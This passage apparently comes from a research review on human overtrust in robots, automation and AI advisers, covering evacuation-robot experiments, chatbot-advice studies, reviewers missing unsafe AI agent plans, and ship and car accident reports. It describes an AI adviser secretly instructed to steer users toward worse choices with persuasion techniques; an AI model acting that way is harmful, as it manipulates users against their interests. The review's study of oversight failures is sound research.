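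The participants overtrusted the robot, but they may not have reasoned badly. Someone who is 55% sure of an answer should change it if an independent adviser disagrees and they believe that adviser is right 65% of the time. The participants' mistake was to overestimate the robot's accuracy, and they had little information with which to correct that estimate. Over a long series, they might have noticed that the robot disagreed with them about half the time. When two judges make unrelated errors and disagree on half of all yes-or-no questions, at least one of them must be doing no better than chance. But participants who struggled to remember the pictures could easily have concluded that they were the ones guessing.

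When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose, which made the problem worse. The robot answered at random, so it was as likely to agree with a wrong answer as with a right one, and its agreement should not have reassured anyone. People were also more likely to defer to the robot if they thought it was intelligent. This fits the theory that people compare the system with themselves, although participants who had just deferred might have rated the robot as intelligent to explain why.

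A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, the most humanlike virtual robot had only modestly more influence than the least humanlike one. The task was deliberately difficult, so the results may not apply to soldiers who have more time, training and other sources of information. There was also no comparison with a robot that gave good advice, so we don't know whether participants would have followed good advice more often than bad, which would have shown some ability to tell them apart.

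### Robots in virtual emergencies

Another study led by UC Merced, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* and reported in December 2026, tested emergencies again with a larger sample and more realistic threats. The Korean journalist 홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that about 300 students entered a virtual copy of the laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on a desk. Some then faced a fire, with the smell of smoke from a device around their necks and warm air from a heater. Others faced a shooting, with recorded screams and breaking glass.

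The robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes, then announced an emergency and told the students to follow it. Of those it tried to lead, 59% went past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot instead switched itself off, every student escaped or hid. The Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also puts the figure at nearly three in five.

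The comparison with the switched-off robot improves on the staged fire because it shows that students could find safety and would look for it if left alone. The 59% who went towards danger did so because of something the robot did, not because the exits were hard to see.

The experiment does not establish that the robot's mistakes had no effect. The robot apparently made them in front of everyone, so there was no comparison group with a faultless robot. If a faultless robot would have led 75% of students into danger, the mistakes protected about one student in six. The robot's admission that it was lost may also have increased students' trust, because they might have inferred that it could recognise its own errors and would say so again if it were unsure of the way out.

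A humanoid robot led 69% of students into danger, compared with 49% for a less humanlike one. If about 100 students met each robot, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 7 to 33 percentage points, so the robot's appearance probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Students who already liked robots were also more likely to follow them.

This effect is larger than the modest one in the drone experiment, perhaps because a humanlike body matters more when people have to walk behind a machine than when they only hear its assessment. The researchers suggest that stress narrows people's attention and makes them seek company, so they treat the robot as a well-meaning companion. That would explain why its form matters, but the experiment did not include a calm situation with the same choice of routes, which could have tested the role of stress.

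A robot that behaves like a human can still lose people's trust when it makes mistakes. In a 2026 experiment with 50 men, described in Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, Topoglu and colleagues compared a socially expressive robot with a motionless one. The expressive robot engaged participants more, but when it began to perform badly, their trust in it fell faster and further, according to George Mason University. Perhaps people judge a friendly robot more harshly when they have time to think about its mistakes, and follow it anyway when they do not. The experiments differed in too many ways to test this.

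Robots can also put people at risk by telling them to stay where they are. UC Merced reports that in another of its virtual-reality studies, more than half of the participants delayed leaving a building because a robot told them to stay. People who stay put do not have to walk past an exit or towards a flame, so the robot's advice may never look obviously wrong to them.

### Trust in the experimenter

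Participants know that a university would not deliberately expose them to a dangerous fire, so someone who smells smoke during a study may suspect that it is artificial and follow the robot out of curiosity or to be helpful. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and his colleagues' own explanations included that participants may have known they were in no real danger, or may have thought that following the robot was part of the task.

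The objection is serious because two people with very different beliefs can see the same risk in following a robot. One is certain that the fire is real and thinks the robot has a 5% chance of leading them into it. The other thinks the robot has a 50% chance of going the wrong way, but only a 10% chance that the fire is real. Both therefore see a 5% chance of walking into a real fire. If the robot is wrong half the time, only the first person overtrusts it, but an experimenter who sees both follow it will count two cases of overtrust.

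Researchers cannot solve the problem simply by making the danger more convincing. Wagner notes that a participant in a convincing fake emergency might panic and get hurt, and that an ethics board has to approve it. At a university, word that the emergency is fake can also spread before the study ends. Wagner's group has tried to confirm its simulation results in physical experiments, with mixed success.

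If people follow a robot only because they feel safe, they should follow one with a bad record as readily as one with a good record. Participants in the staged fire did, so that experiment does little to answer the objection. In Nayyar and Wagner's online emergency, participants sat at home computers and could not have feared a real fire, yet earlier mistakes and a fleeing crowd both made them less likely to follow the robot, so at least some of them were judging it.

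The objection also predicts that people will follow a robot more readily when the danger is less believable. The Georgia Tech results suggest the opposite, since people abandoned a bad robot in the maze game but followed one in a building full of smoke. The comparison is not decisive, however, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Robinette's maze offered a bonus or a chance to "survive", so participants had a reason to avoid a poor guide even though they were safe. In the building, participants had to disregard a machine that the researchers had introduced as their guide.

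The UC Merced laboratory designed its simulator with this objection in mind. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with a gunman. Participants first explore a peaceful building for two minutes while the robot follows them. The robot tells them that they can go anywhere and that any visible exit will work, then lets them choose the way out. It also says that its software is separate from the program that chooses the events, so they have no reason to think it knows where the gunman is.

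These steps make it unlikely that people follow the robot because they think the simulation allows nothing else. They do less to rule out that people follow because they think the researchers want them to. The robot explains the study, teaches participants to walk in the simulator and tells them when to fill in each questionnaire. By the time it says "follow me", they have been obeying it for some time, and have been right to do so. The switched-off robot gives no instructions, so comparing it with a talking robot cannot separate trust in the robot from a habit of doing as it says. A recorded voice from the ceiling, giving the same bad directions, would be a better comparison.

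People sometimes obey robots for reasons other than believing them. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) gave participants a tedious task under a robot's direction. About half continued after saying they wanted to stop. The task involved no danger that participants could misjudge and no answer that the robot could get wrong. The robot's body made no detectable difference, and Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. If this kind of obedience carries over to emergencies, some of the people who followed a robot past an exit may have done so while doubting its directions.

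The objection is weaker against the experiments without physical danger. Participants in the drone study were not in danger themselves, though they might have assumed that researchers would not supply an adviser with no relevant information. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, both groups had the same reasons to trust the researchers, so this trust cannot explain why one group caught far more failures than the other.

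In Skitka's experiment, the experimenters had vouched for the instruments but not for the automated aid. Students who trusted the experimenters and checked the instruments would have avoided commission errors by rejecting every wrong instruction from the aid, yet the students followed most of those instructions. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that people will follow a machine against better information, although nobody's life was at stake.

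Holbrook and colleagues plan to make the stakes real by dressing participants in a suit that electrically stimulates their muscles and nerves, so that a virtual injury hurts. Participants may still be certain that the researchers will not let them come to serious harm, but they would have a reason to avoid the gunman. If they followed the robot anyway, curiosity would be a less plausible explanation.

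## Experiments with AI advisers and agents

Researchers can study trust in chatbots by asking people questions and showing them an AI's answers, without having to stage a fire or a shooting as researchers who study robots in emergencies do. In 2026 several teams used such experiments to test how AI advice affects people's doubts, which errors people catch when they check an AI's work, and how they later explain choices that an AI influenced. In many of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in normal use.

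### Advice in place of "I don't know"

Many experiments on advice do not let people decline to answer when they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that did, with 3,132 people in total. Every participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. Few people write about such details online, so language models tend to make them up. The chatbot in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

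Some participants answered alone and others had access to the chatbot. In Studies 1a to 3, those with access could ask for its answer to each question, while in Study 4 the answer appeared automatically. The table covers only participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy. Blank and nonsensical responses count as "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues report accuracy only for the last three studies.

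| Study | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

"I don't know" answers fell most in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. That study repeated Study 1a with prerecorded chatbot answers, because the live chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. When Marcoccia and colleagues pooled the groups that were not paid for accuracy, they found that 27.5% of responses were right without AI and 9.2% with it.

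In Study 3, people without the chatbot gave 28 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 32 "I don't know" responses per 100 questions. People with the chatbot gave 11 right answers, 87 wrong answers and two "I don't know" responses. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 replaced "I don't know" and 17 replaced right answers, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

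Study 2 also recorded people's confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, their confidence averaged 29.6 and they were right 28% of the time, so if the ratings are percentages, their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy. With AI, their average confidence rose to 75.9 while their accuracy fell to 10%. The disappearance of "I don't know" answers, which people presumably rated low, does not explain most of the rise. Even if everyone who said "I don't know" had reported zero confidence, the average for the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

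These participants had little reason to answer "I don't know", since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But their reported confidence of 76% suggests that they believed the chatbot's answers and were not merely guessing. "I don't know" answers also remained rare when participants lost money for mistakes.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, so they cannot tell whether people believed the chatbot was reliable or found its answer convincing because it was fluent. They contrast their results with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Much of that research concerns estimates, where a person can compromise between two numbers, but someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is has no initial answer to combine with the chatbot's.

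The marking may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. One question asks what vehicle a character drives, and the list of acceptable answers includes "a car". A person answering alone might write "a car" and be marked correct, while someone who copied the chatbot's more precise but wrong answer, "Fiat 500", would be marked incorrect. This could affect accuracy on that question but not the number of "I don't know" answers.

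### Requested and automatic advice

People who ask for advice may be more inclined to follow it than people who see it without asking, because they have already decided they want it. If so, advice shown automatically should have less effect. Comparing Studies 3 and 4 tests this, because they differed only in how participants received the advice.

Automatic advice had at least as much effect as advice people had to request. "I don't know" answers fell to 2% when people could request advice and to 1% when it appeared automatically, and accuracy fell to 11% and 7%, respectively. But the two studies recruited people separately, and those who could request advice saw it on almost as many questions (an average of 5.27 out of six, or 88%) as those who received it automatically (100%). The comparison might turn out differently for easier questions, where fewer people would ask for help.

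The small difference suggests that letting people choose whether to consult an AI does little to protect them when they find every question hard. On easier questions, automatic advice might do more damage, because it would also reach people who would have answered correctly on their own.

### Following right and wrong answers

Marcoccia and colleagues' chatbot was so rarely right that they could not compare people's responses to good and bad advice. Shaw and Nave made this comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), using seven reasoning puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

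In their first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, whether or not it was going to be right.

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. That gap of about 13 percentage points measures how well they could tell good advice from bad. People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly overall. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

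The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because it includes people who would have given the same wrong answer, such as ten cents, on their own. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people most easily reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, although it includes puzzles that people answered without consulting the chatbot. If people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, consulting it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points.

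Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person gives a tool part of the work but keeps thinking about the problem. The experiment recorded participants' answers rather than their thinking, so it could not distinguish someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading.

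Access to the chatbot also raised people's overall confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. The rise was smaller than the one Marcoccia and colleagues found, perhaps because most people already think they can solve a puzzle that has a tempting answer.

This experiment also gives unusually direct evidence that a trust questionnaire can predict overreliance. Participants answered three items from Jian's trust questionnaire, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. For a person who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers, that would mean following about 93%. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and assumed it was right. The items were also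 about trust in general, so the result does not establish that faith items would predict overreliance as well or better.

Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments, bringing the total to 1,372 people. People still followed the chatbot's wrong answers when they had little time, and when they were paid for each right answer and got feedback after each puzzle.

### Checking an AI's work

AI companies ask people to judge AI outputs, for example to find out whether a model has lied or an automated plan is dangerous. As outputs grow longer and harder to judge, the companies may give these people an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help makes people better at finding a model's errors. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item under each of three conditions,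 and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

In one condition, people worked alone. In another, they saw up to three possible answers in random order from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short argument. In the third, Google's model Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

AI help barely changed overall accuracy. Groups answered 62.5% of items correctly without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But the groups with help got different items right than the groups without it. The table shows the published rates for Sonnet applied to 1,000 items.

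| | Group right without help | Group right with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet gets right by itself (653) | 498 | 545 |
| Items Sonnet gets wrong by itself (347) | 127 | 71 |

On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The help made little difference to overall accuracy, but a company that employs people to catch a model's errors gains little when they agree with it more often on the items it already gets right.

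Sonnet's suggestions could be dangerous when people review an AI agent's plans. Groups recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help and 81.2% with the suggestions. The share they missed therefore nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 18.8%.

People saw Sonnet's suggestions in random order, with no indication of its confidence, so they did not know which one it favoured. Yet on a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random among the three. Either the argument for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people and the model found the same wrong answer attractive. In both cases, hiding the model's confidence was not enough to make people's judgement independent of it.

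Shi and colleagues do not treat the differences between conditions as proof that the help caused the missed errors. They also defined a model's errors by the answers it gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the answers people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the model working alone could search the web but the assistant could not. Group accuracy on one of these sets fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions. People may have done worse there because the suggestions were poor, not because people became less willing to disagree.

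Other experiments give a better view of where checking fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work contained a hidden defect, such as a mistake in how a program handled refunds. Across 71 tasks, they did the following:

- In 40 tasks, they examined risks connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35 of these, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
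- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they fixed it.

People who had evidence of a problem usually understood it. The largest group of failures came earlier, in the 31 tasks where people never examined the relevant kind of risk. In the first round of the study, they carried out some further check in about 92% of tasks, so they had not simply accepted the agent's work. A person can check an AI's output carefully and still miss an error because they look in the wrong place. Telling them to trust the AI less might only lead to more checks of the wrong kind.

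### Choices with no correct answer

An analyst's most important choices may have no correct answer to check them against. *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 people who specialise in working out causes from data. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate whether an advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, then recommended whether to expand or end the service. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% before it would expand the service.

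The analysts faced four methodological decisions, each with two reasonable options. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), they could, for example, measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and compare farms' levels of productivity or their changes over time. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

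The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, but this overstates its influence because they would have agreed with it about half the time by chance. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the results imply that its preference determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured. The agent happened to favour that option in half of these cases, which accounts for the remaining 14 percentage points of agreement.

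The agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already taken a position. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch sides if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

Researchers cannot calculate an overreliance rate from these decisions, because if both options are reasonable, there are no wrong outputs to accept. They also cannot say that an analyst who followed the agent every time made a mistake. The coin flip lets them measure the agent's influence without deciding which option is better, but they still cannot determine how much influence is too much.

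One answer is that the influence did no harm, because the agent gave real arguments and both options were defensible. Analysts with little time may sensibly accept a reasonable proposal. Accepting a colleague's suggestion in the same way is not usually considered a failure of judgement.

A choice between two statistically sound methods can still matter to the people who asked for the analysis. If a cooperative has plenty of land and little money, yield per unit of cost may be more useful to it than yield per hectare. An analyst who considered the cooperative's needs would have a reason to prefer one measure, which the coin flip did not provide. Deferring to the agent is a mistake here if the analyst knows something relevant about the client but follows the agent's preference instead.

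The influence also matters more when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose 100 independent teams study a question and, without an agent, would divide equally between two methods. A reader could see from their disagreement how much the conclusion depended on the method. If all the teams used an agent with the same preference, and it influenced them as much as in the trial, about 86 would choose the same method. The reader might take this agreement as strong evidence that the method was better, although most teams had followed a single adviser.

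The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and uncertain effect of 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst can therefore make the final decision independently and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the agent's preferences on earlier decisions. Having experts approve only the final recommendation would not prevent this.

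When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had used, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The low rate of mentions is weak evidence that they did not notice the agent's influence, because people who justify a statistical method normally give the reasons for it without saying who suggested it. An analyst could have repeated the agent's argument after considering it and agreeing. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that participants may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along with the agent.

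The trial has other limits. The cooperative did not exist, so nobody would suffer from a poor choice, and the instruction to argue for one side may have made the agent more persuasive than usual. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to depend on small decisions in the analysis.

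### Advisers with a hidden aim

A company could design an AI adviser to promote its own products. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a secret instruction to promote a worse option, and one had both this instruction and a set of established techniques for influencing people.

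The two advisers with a hidden aim made the odds that a person would prefer a worse option about five to eight times as high. If 20% of people would prefer a worse option after neutral advice, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise this to about 56%. Nonalgorithmic reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

Most people still found the two advisers with a hidden aim helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% found one helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The lower ratings suggest that some people noticed a problem. But a company that saw 87% of customers rate its adviser as helpful would probably not suspect that it was making their decisions worse.

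This is a failure of purpose-based trust, because users were mistaken about what the adviser was for. Learning how much it knew would not have corrected the mistake. An adviser could describe every fitness tracker accurately and still emphasise the facts that favour a poor one, and a user who checked only whether its statements were true would have little reason to object.

### Novices and experts

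Experts should be harder to mislead because they can check advice against more knowledge and are usually more confident in themselves. The evidence supports this for some kinds of work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals with different levels of data science skill take a real company's hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, even though they finished less as a result.

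An employer who judged these people by how much they completed would therefore have favoured those who checked least. The sample is too small to show how much difference expertise makes. It also can't show whether any difference comes from experts' knowledge or from a habit of checking colleagues' work, which they may have learned long before they used an AI.

Experts still miss many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. However, they seldom changed their own ratings to match the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. Failing to object to an AI's error is less harmful if the expert's own judgement remains on record.

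In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI also did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the specialists, IT之家 reports. But with 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. A comparison of the 25 more experienced analysts with the 25 less experienced ones would have a 95% confidence interval extending about ten percentage points either side of the estimated difference in how often they followed the agent, even on the generous assumption that each person's four decisions were unrelated.

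The kind of task may explain why expertise helped in one case and made no clear difference in the other. A data scientist can recognise an invalid solution because it contradicts what they know, but an expert choosing between two reasonable methods sees nothing wrong with the agent's proposal. Expertise may even make an agent's argument easier to follow and to repeat convincingly later.

Experience and education can also have different effects, so they are not interchangeable signs of expertise. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, 976 managers worked on a strategy problem using a system of several AI agents, GPT-4o or no AI. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident even though their work was no better. Perhaps experienced managers had seen plausible strategies fail.

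None of these experiments gave the same wrong advice to large groups of novices and experts. That would be the clearest test, if the researchers also recorded what each group would have answered alone. Otherwise, novices might accept the wrong advice more often only because they had fewer correct answers to give up.

### When the AI is wrong less often

Several of these experiments made errors much more common than they are in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave told their chatbot to answer half of the puzzles incorrectly, although a current model would rarely fail such puzzles otherwise. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on three newer models in July 2026. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Shi and colleagues chose sets of tasks on which a model scored below 70%. The results of these experiments show how people respond to errors, not whether people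 are better off using AI.

Participants may also have followed wrong answers because they had good experience with chatbots outside the experiment. Someone whose chatbot answers nine in ten factual questions correctly has reason to prefer its answer to a guess that is right three times in ten. If an experimenter then gives them a chatbot that is always wrong, without telling them, their trust is too high for that chatbot, but they may have formed it sensibly.

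To estimate the net effect, researchers need to know how much people gain from right advice as well as how much they lose from wrong advice. If *g* is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, *l* the loss when it is wrong and *p* the share of cases in which it is right, access to the AI improves overall accuracy when

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*,

which means that *p* must be greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). The table applies this to Shaw and Nave's first experiment and to the two kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested. The last column assumes that people would respond to advice in the same way if the AI were right 95% of the time.

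| Experiment | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed to help | Net gain at 95% AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 25.2 points | 14.3 points | 36% | 23 points |
| Safety tasks, suggested answers | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 69% | 6 points |
| Safety tasks, smaller questions | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 56% | 10 points |

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a chatbot's errors, but not that access to the chatbot made them worse at the puzzles overall.

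Trials that don't alter the AI can measure the net effect directly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the papers in debt cases, in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded. Those with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate, making 62% fewer errors on one kind of account balance and 48% fewer on the debtor's address. IT之家 reports that in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. If the analysts in the two groups were comparable, the agent greatly improved the technical quality of their work while determining many of their choices.

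People would probably respond differently to a more accurate AI. Moray's argument implies that people should check a system less as its failures become rarer, so a person who seldom sees an AI fail may accept a larger share of its errors.

This change can do only limited harm in routine work. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong and followed 79.8% of the answers they saw, so they accepted wrong answers on about 21% of all puzzles. If a chatbot were wrong on 5% of puzzles, even a person who always consulted it and believed every answer would accept wrong answers on just 5% of them, despite an overreliance rate of 100%.

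A reviewer's objections also become less reliable as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer catches 44% of errors and objects to 10% of correct outputs, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. If the AI is wrong in 250 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer makes 110 correct objections and 75 mistaken ones. If it is wrong in 50, the reviewer makes 22 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the AI at every objection would remove more errors than it introduced only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong less often than that, most objections will be mistaken, so the reviewer should treat an objection as a reason to look again.

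Average accuracy matters less when a reviewer's job is to stop an AI agent from taking one disastrous action in 10,000. In that job, the fall in error-catching that Shi and colleagues found matters even if the AI becomes much more accurate, because the reviewer is there to catch the remaining errors.

Greater accuracy also does little to reduce the influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues measured, because an agent that makes no factual mistakes can still favour one reasonable option over another. It does not protect a customer from an adviser with a hidden aim either, because a more capable adviser might know which fitness tracker would suit the customer best and be better at selling them a different one.

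## Accidents and records of everyday use

Accident investigations and usage records cover real work, where failures are rarer than in most experiments and mistakes can be fatal. But investigators usually have to infer what people believed from what they did, so they struggle to distinguish overtrust from the effects of a poor display, too little training or a moment of carelessness.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

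On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the navigation error to a loose cable.

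About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable came off its GPS aerial. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading. The autopilot's software did not check the part of the signal that marked the data as invalid, so it kept steering by these estimates without correcting for wind and current. Over the next 33 hours the ship drifted west while its map display showed it on course.

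The receiver chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's coordinates from the same small screen every hour, but they testified that they had not seen the letters.

Two of the crew's checks depended on the faulty data. The autopilot would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning position. Once the GPS receiver also used dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions agreed. The master also required officers to plot the ship's position by hand, but they took the coordinates from the GPS.

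The ship had an independent system, Loran-C, which found its position from radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. If the ship drifted at a steady rate of half a mile an hour, the difference should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. A check in the first hour or two would have revealed little, because the two systems' readings normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda.

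The crew had several more chances to discover the error that evening.

| Time | What the crew saw | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 pm | A radar target where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | Took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it |
| From 8:30 pm | A yellow light, then several high red lights | Acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing more |
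| 9:45 pm | No sign of the second buoy | Told the master that he had seen it |
| After 10:10 pm | Blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledged the report but did nothing more |
| 10:20 pm | The ship veered unexpectedly | Switched to manual steering |
| 10:25 pm | The ship ran aground | – |

The radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the shipping lanes. The red lights were on Nantucket. The second officer, on watch from 8 pm, said he had reported seeing the missing buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and the radar might have failed to pick it up.

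The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with inadequate training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on the evidence. Overtrust explains the last few hours better than it explains the day before, because an officer could miss a one-second chirp in another room without overestimating the GPS. The autopilot's alarm had usually sounded during earlier GPS faults, so the officers had some reason to take its silence as a sign that all was well. But they trusted the alarm too much, since it could not detect this kind of fault.

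The second officer, by contrast, had the lookouts' reports and had failed to find a buoy, but he gave more weight to the map. This resembles the commission errors in Skitka's experiment, in which students followed an aid that the gauges contradicted. But trust in a machine does not fully explain why he misled the master. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, with three weeks of on-the-job training, and may not have wanted to admit that he could not find the buoy.

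A simpler mistake also mattered, though it was forgetfulness and not overtrust. The officers normally set an alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the ship, but on this voyage they left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the usual setting, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.

### Two crashes in hands-free cars

Ford's BlueCruise steers, accelerates and brakes on certain motorways while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel. In early 2024, two Fords using it struck stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes data from a camera that tracked the drivers' eyes.

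In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, the car was travelling at about 75 mph. Its driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the stationary car for about 12 seconds.

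The system had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but it classed him as attentive during the final five seconds. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away about 96% of the time without a warning. At 75 mph, a car travels about 550 feet in five seconds.

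The owner's manual did not mention that above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow down for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for road signs and bridges. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to identify a stationary car with enough confidence in these conditions. A driver who had seen the car slow down for traffic many times could easily have expected it to stop for this stationary car.

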